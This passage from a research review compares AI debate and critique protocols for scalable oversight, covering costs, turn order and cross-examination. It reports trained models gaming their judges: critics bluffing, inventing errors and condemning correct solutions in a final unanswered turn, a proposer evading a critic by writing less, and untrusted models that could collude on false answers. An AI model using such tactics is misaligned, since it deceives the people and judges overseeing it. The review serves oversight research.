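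Longer debates also use more computing power, so Arcadia Alignment gave a proposer without a critic extra thinking space, equal to the longest critique and rebuttal combined. Debate still did better on programs and ARC puzzles, so length doesn't explain the gains from replies on those tasks. On Lean proofs, the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

The main study covered only 28 questions, ten of them programming problems. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly no more than 60% of the time. It found similar trends on another 30 questions, picked at random from those the model got right only some of the time. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one. The judge answered with a single word in the main tests, but letting it reason on the programming problems changed little.

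Best-of-n also differs from training because it selects solutions to one question at a time, so a trick that works on one question can't spread to the next. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, such tricks spread to almost every solution. A protocol that resists best-of-n selection could therefore still fail in a long training run.

### Whether the critic has to be trained

In Arcadia Alignment's tests, selecting the harshest critiques barely improved the solutions. An ordinary prompted critic was about as useful. Optimising the rebuttals also added little. The data were too noisy to rule out a small benefit, especially on programming problems with rebuttals.

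A follow-up analysis in the comments on the study helps explain this. Averaging the judge's score over several ordinary critiques had a large effect because it reduced the noise in the score. Using the same number of critiques to find the most damaging one usually added little beyond this. The exception was again programming with rebuttals, where the proposer could answer false accusations.

Kenton and colleagues concluded the opposite, that training the proposer and critic together is essential. In their preliminary experiments, training the proposer with a fixed critic worked no better than training it without one, and sometimes worked worse.

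*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about how a fixed critic can fail. Its critic proposes one specific way an answer may be wrong, such as an input that would break a program. An external validator checks the claim and decides who wins, so the critic can't win by sounding convincing.

In their programming experiment, the share of a fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. The share stayed above 39% when the critic trained along with the proposer. The fixed critic's tests had become small variations on one another, and the proposer learned to avoid them without fixing its underlying mistakes.

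The difference in final performance was small. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model's score rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the fixed critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. The model solved only two more problems with the trained critic than with the fixed one.

An experiment with biographies shows more clearly how a proposer can evade a critic. When the critic was fixed, 82.5% of the facts in the biographies were correct, slightly more than the 81.7% when the critic was trained too. But the proposer achieved this by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts with the fixed critic, compared with 21.6 with the trained one.

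These results are compatible if a fixed critic works at first and becomes less useful as the proposer adapts. Best-of-n selection would show little of this decline because the proposer can't learn the critic's habits across questions. Kenton and colleagues' frozen critics also came from outside the training run, which might have made them worse for other reasons. Long training runs probably need a critic that changes with the proposer, but experiments still need a fixed critic as a baseline.

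Training both sides doesn't guarantee success either. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models in prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks up a claim and the other estimates the probability of each part. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed little information. They had only one billion parameters each and had to discuss stories of several thousand words, so they may have been too weak to debate properly. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. The result is a reason not to assume that models will learn the strategies in a proof, but it is weak evidence about what stronger models would do.

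### Better solutions from worse verdicts

A critic can improve the proposer even while it makes the judge worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment that another group ran at about the same time. Qwen3-30B was both proposer and critic, and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge. The experiment used easier competition problems and limited each turn to 768 tokens, or several hundred words.

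In this Qwen experiment, the proposer became more accurate when trained with a critic than without one, but less accurate than when trained with true answers as the reward. This held for a two-turn debate that ended with the critique and for a four-turn debate in which the critic answered the proposer's rebuttal. Each was run only once, and the advantage disappeared when a copy of Qwen3-30B replaced the weak judge.

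In the four-turn debates, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, even correct ones. It also learned to agree at first that the solution seemed correct, then condemn it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

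A made-up example shows how solutions can improve under such a judge. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. If 70 of every 100 solutions are correct, the judge is right only about 36% of the time. But a correct solution has a 10% chance of earning a reward and a wrong one only 2%, so training still favours correct solutions. Arcadia Alignment also notes that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

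Hacking by a lone proposer harms the solutions more than hacking by a critic does. If persuasive wrong solutions win approval more often than honest correct ones, the reward favours wrong solutions, and further training makes the proposer worse. Hacking by a critic may only make rewards rarer, as long as correct solutions still survive criticism more often than wrong ones. If the critic wins almost every time, as it did before Kenton and colleagues introduced word limits, too little training signal remains.

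Accurate verdicts, accurate solutions and honest critiques are therefore separate outcomes, and training produced them in different combinations.

| Experiment | Verdicts | Solutions | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge with critique | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Improved and stayed near their peak | Real errors mixed with quibbles |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge with critique | Less stable than with the standard judge | Better than without a critic | Frequent bluffs |
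| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge with critique and rebuttal | More stable than with a critique alone | Nearly as good as with the standard judge and a critique | Still often bluffs |
| Qwen experiment, four turns | Much worse as training continued | Improved | Harsh and often false |

Kenton and colleagues care mainly about the solutions, so after training they would keep only the proposer's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie if this leads to better solutions. They were still disappointed by how often the critic relied on emphasis instead of substance.

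Another of their tests supports this separation. They instructed the proposer to give wrong answers, and in some runs also instructed the critic to mislead the judge. Rewards gradually overrode the proposer's instruction, and its peak accuracy was about as high as in normal training. With the weakened judge, the misleading critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, but the proposer learned to solve the problems anyway. Telling a model to mislead is a mild test, though, because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop as easily.

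A correct verdict doesn't require an accurate critique either. In one of Arcadia Alignment's debates, a program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For a central point with two others attached, the program's formula gives 6. An unsuccessful critique also arrived at 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique claimed that the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Both the program and the stronger critique were wrong. The answer is 5, because the first move reaches one outer point and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average.

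Honest critiques may be hard to obtain even when the critic knows the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too unlikely to change its initial verdict.

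Judging only the final answer to a mathematics problem adds another obstacle. Even if a critic has found a real flaw in the working, the judge can't tell whether the answer is right just by checking that step, so it has to solve the problem itself.

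## Consequences for the design of debate protocols

A developer should decide separately whether to include a second side and whether to include direct replies. In most of the experiments, the second side accounted for most of the improvement. It also adds less delay, because two advocates can write at the same time, whereas a reply has to wait for the speech it answers.

### What each protocol costs

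Suppose an opening case or proposed solution takes 300 words, and a critique, rebuttal or later speech takes 150. An AI judge reads everything once and gives a verdict. In the three-round debate, the debaters take their turns simultaneously.

| Protocol | Model calls, including the judge | Calls that must wait for another | Steps in sequence | Words the judge reads | Words all models read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
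| Lone advocate | 2 | 1 | 2 | 300 | 300 |
| Two independent advocates | 3 | 1 | 2 | 600 | 600 |
| Answer and critique | 3 | 2 | 3 | 450 | 750 |
| Answer, critique and rebuttal | 4 | 3 | 4 | 600 | 1,350 |
| Three-round debate | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1,200 | 4,200 |

The last column grows fastest because each debater rereads the transcript before every new speech. With sequential turns, the three-round debate would also take seven steps instead of four.

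The table leaves out private reasoning and any source text. If the advocates have to read a 5,000-word story before each speech, that adds 10,000 words for two independent advocates and 30,000 for the three-round debaters, unless the software can reuse the earlier reading. If the judge is a person, their time probably matters more than any of this. At 240 words a minute, they would read the three-round debate in five minutes and an answer with a critique in about two.

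The extra calls matter less in training. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues (2026), the judge voted eight times on each solution, so adding a critic raises the number of calls only from nine to ten, and a rebuttal raises it to eleven. The bigger drawback is that the model has more to learn. Each example trains one randomly chosen turn, so only about half the examples train the first solution when there is a critic, and about a third when there is also a rebuttal. Training with a critic took more steps to reach peak accuracy. Using separate models for the two roles would stop them from interfering with each other's learning but double the memory needed.

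### When each protocol is reasonable

| Situation | Reasonable choice | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The judge lacks information and has to choose between given answers | Two independent advocates | Experiments with hidden stories |
| The judge lacks skill, and an AI has to produce the answer | Answer and critique, if the critic is better than the judge at recognising errors | Experiments with code and puzzles |
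| The same, but no available critic is better than the judge | Lone advocate, or the answer alone | Experiments with code |
| The verdict is a training reward, and the judge can do some checking itself | Answer and critique | Training experiments in mathematics |
| The verdict is a training reward, and the judge can hardly check anything | Answer, critique and rebuttal | One set of training experiments in mathematics |
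| The argument is too long for the judge to check | Many rounds that narrow the dispute | Theory |

The first recommendation changes if the verdict will be used as a training reward. Developers should then train the advocates against each other, even if the advocates never reply to each other, because Arnesen and colleagues' one-turn debaters helped the judge more than separately trained consultants did.

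If an AI has to produce the answers, a critic is a better use of a second call than another solution, which may contain the same mistake.

I would not rule out a three-round debate for human judges who cannot see the source. The debates that helped such judges lasted about three rounds, and nobody has tested whether one round would have helped them as much.

### Making the order of turns fair

Simultaneous turns are the usual remedy for the last speaker's advantage. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), for example, has the models give their opening, rebuttal and final speeches simultaneously. Both final speeches still go unanswered, so either debater can save a misleading claim for the end.

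A ban on new evidence in the last speech would limit this. The debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had such a rule. But the rule can hurt an honest debater. In a two-round version of the Teena debate, it would have kept out the quotation in which Teena's mother asks what a radioisotope is.

The judge still reads simultaneous speeches in some order, so a developer can have the judge read the transcript twice, with the speeches swapped the second time, and average the two verdicts. For the three-round debate in the table, this adds one call and 1,200 words of reading. If the debate is sequential, the developer has to rerun it with the other model opening, as Carro and colleagues did, which would add seven calls for a debate of the same length.

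A person can't read the same debate afresh, so swapping the order for human judges requires a second person. Extra judges may improve accuracy anyway. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the accuracy of weighted votes among several people rose by 19 points, from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while single judges gained 16 points. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain.

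Swapping the speaking order is safer than correcting for order bias, because the direction of the bias isn't clear. AI judges have tended to favour the last speaker, while the human judges of the detective-story debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* did better when the correct side spoke first. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the correct side first in two of the four, so the human result may partly reflect those two stories being easier.

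Experiments have found evidence that order can sway judges. The preference for simultaneous turns rests more on fairness, since Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy did not differ significantly between simultaneous and sequential turns.

### Discouraging spurious attacks

Training can make the last word more harmful. In the Qwen experiment, the critic learned to agree with solutions at first and then condemn them in its final turn. The researchers suggested two changes but have not reported testing either. One is to have the proposer and critic write final statements simultaneously, which adds a model call but no extra step. The proposer would get a last chance to defend the solution, but without seeing the critic's reversal.

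The other suggestion is to penalize a critic heavily when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious. This would also discourage some useful criticism. Suppose a critic gains 1 point for a correct objection and loses 3 for a false one. Objecting raises its expected score only if it is more than 75% sure the objection is correct, so a critic who is 60% sure it has found a real error will keep quiet.

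Someone also has to decide which objections are false. If a weak judge decides, the proposer can learn to call every objection false. An external check, like the validator in Wu and colleagues' programming experiment, avoids this problem but is available only for some tasks.

Milder measures have not worked in training. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, instructions to be honest had no lasting effect, and preliminary runs that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic. Of the remedies discussed here, only their word limits have direct support from training experiments. The limits leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error, however, and it can still invent a quotation in fewer than 50 words.

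Word limits don't remove other kinds of rhetoric either. The detective-story study tested four tricks: repeating an early framing, using fallacies, adding jargon and adding length. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of them, and 369 people each judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

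The researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent answered the original version and never had a chance to point out the trick. The result therefore doesn't show that replies fail to protect judges from rhetoric. The study also used only debates in which the trick had moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the effect may be larger than usual.

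Pointing out the trick might have helped. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers suggest giving judges a checklist that covers evidence, logic and answers to counterarguments, which would be easy to provide but is untested. People who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations, but the first group may have been better judges to begin with.

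### Narrowing the dispute and holding debaters to their words

While limits and penalties make replies less harmful, Barnes and Christiano tried to make replies more useful. In their early free-form debates between people, dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

Each round is therefore about one disputed claim. Each debater states an answer and the smaller claims that support it, then objects to the other's claims. One claim and the objection to it become the subject of the next round, and the process repeats. At the end, the judge decides only who is right about the last claim.

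This exposed another problem, which one of their examples illustrates. A dishonest debater says that there are five prime numbers up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and supports this by claiming that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The dishonest debater can answer a challenge to the first claim by listing 2, 3 and 5, or a challenge to the second by listing 5 and 7. Each claim is defensible on its own because "between" can include or exclude 5.

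Cross-examination removes this freedom. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent that has seen the debate only up to an earlier point. Here, the question is whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy answers no, the second claim is false, because only 7 is left. If it answers yes, the two ranges overlap and the total counts 5 twice. The copy hasn't seen which claim the honest debater will attack, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If the dishonest debater later uses the other meaning, the honest debater can quote the copy's answer to the judge.

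In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the complexity class for debate with cross-examination as NEXP, compared with PSPACE without it. NEXP covers questions whose "yes" answers may need exponentially long proofs. Such a proof is too long for a transcript, but questioning separate copies of a debater can test whether they give consistent details of it.

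Copying an AI debater is easy, and the judge has to read only the answers that a debater quotes. But each question requires another model call, and an honest model may give inconsistent answers by chance, so debaters may have to repeat questions. Barnes and Christiano also worried that training might be unstable. A debater would do better if its own copies agreed with one another but it remained unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy of the same model.

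Narrowing suits some questions better than others. Irving and colleagues note that many judgements combine several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. One debater can summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly if the parts combine in a simple way, such as addition, but may not otherwise. For example, a judge who settles one dispute about a drug's side effects may still not know whether its benefits outweigh them.

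Support for both techniques comes from theory and informal trials with people. Barnes and Christiano found cross-examination promising in several practical examples but did not measure how much it improved judges' accuracy.

### How many checks a judge has to make

Narrowing a dispute is supposed to save the judge's time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how much it could save. They define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays perfectly.

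Suppose a calculation consists of a million simple logical operations in 1,000 layers, with each layer using results from the one before. The debaters can start at the final result and work backwards, choosing at each layer which earlier result to follow, until they reach one bit of the original data. The transcript is only about 1,000 bits long, but the judge reads all of it, plus that bit of data.

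Alternatively, one debater can write out every result and the other can point to an error, as they did in the shorter calculation with 1,024 operations. The transcript is now more than a million bits long, but the judge reads only 23 bits, including 20 that give the location of the disputed operation. Doubling the number of operations adds one bit to what the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also call this method cross-examination, although it doesn't involve questioning a copy of a debater.

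A designer can reduce how much the judge reads by making the debaters write more, but only up to a point. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge has to read about 20 bits. Even a judge who chooses what to read at random, and is allowed to be wrong a third of the time, has to read about 17.

Bits are an awkward measure of human work because most of the 23 bits only tell the judge where to look, which leaves a single judgement to make. A person who judges such steps correctly 95% of the time will reach the right verdict about 95% of the time. If a protocol needed 20 independent judgements and all of them had to be right, the same person would reach the right verdict about 36% of the time. Designers should therefore minimise the number of judgements, even if the judge has to read a little more to understand each one.

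A protocol could apply this by showing the judge only the disputed step and the definitions needed to understand it, whereas most judges now read the whole transcript. This recommendation rests entirely on theory that assumes debaters with unlimited ability and a judge who never misapplies the rules. If the honest debater can't find the error, it can't point the judge to the step that contains it. Prover-estimator debate tries to solve this problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list tests with real language models as an open problem.

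### Letting advocates change their minds

Most debates require both advocates to defend their answers to the end. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a protocol without this requirement. Two AI models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the premise or step on which the disagreement depends (the crux). Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have had five such turns. A weaker model then gives the final verdict.

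The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. The table shows average accuracy with two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
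| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Debate did about as well as picking one of the two answers at random. Double consultancy did better, so replies between advocates who could not concede seem to have hurt these judges more than they helped. Disagreement resolution also has replies, but did better than both on average. This suggests that the improvement came from letting advocates concede, although double consultancy still did better for GPT-4o and Claude. With more capable judges, debate did about three points better than disagreement resolution.

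The judge contributed very little to the new protocol. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. The protocol's accuracy is therefore mostly that of the two models together, and always taking the stronger model's answer would have been slightly more accurate.

But a developer may not know which model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison on questions chosen so that each model was right about half the time. Always trusting the same model would then score about 50%, but disagreement resolution averaged 59% across the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets. So the discussion did more than make the weaker model defer to the stronger one. But it didn't always help. On the hardest set of questions, GPT-4o and Claude often agreed on the wrong answer, and accuracy was only about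 35%.

The protocol needs five model calls if the models agree after one exchange and 13 if they use all five turns. If both models start with the same wrong answer, they have no disagreement to resolve, so the protocol doesn't protect against the error.

These experiments support letting advocates concede when the judge is very weak and the advocates are reasonably trustworthy. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, and they did not use the protocol in training. If two untrusted models both preferred a false answer, they could agree on it, and this judge would almost certainly accept it, since agreement alone was nearly always enough. Rewarding models for answers the judge accepts might even teach them to agree on false answers.
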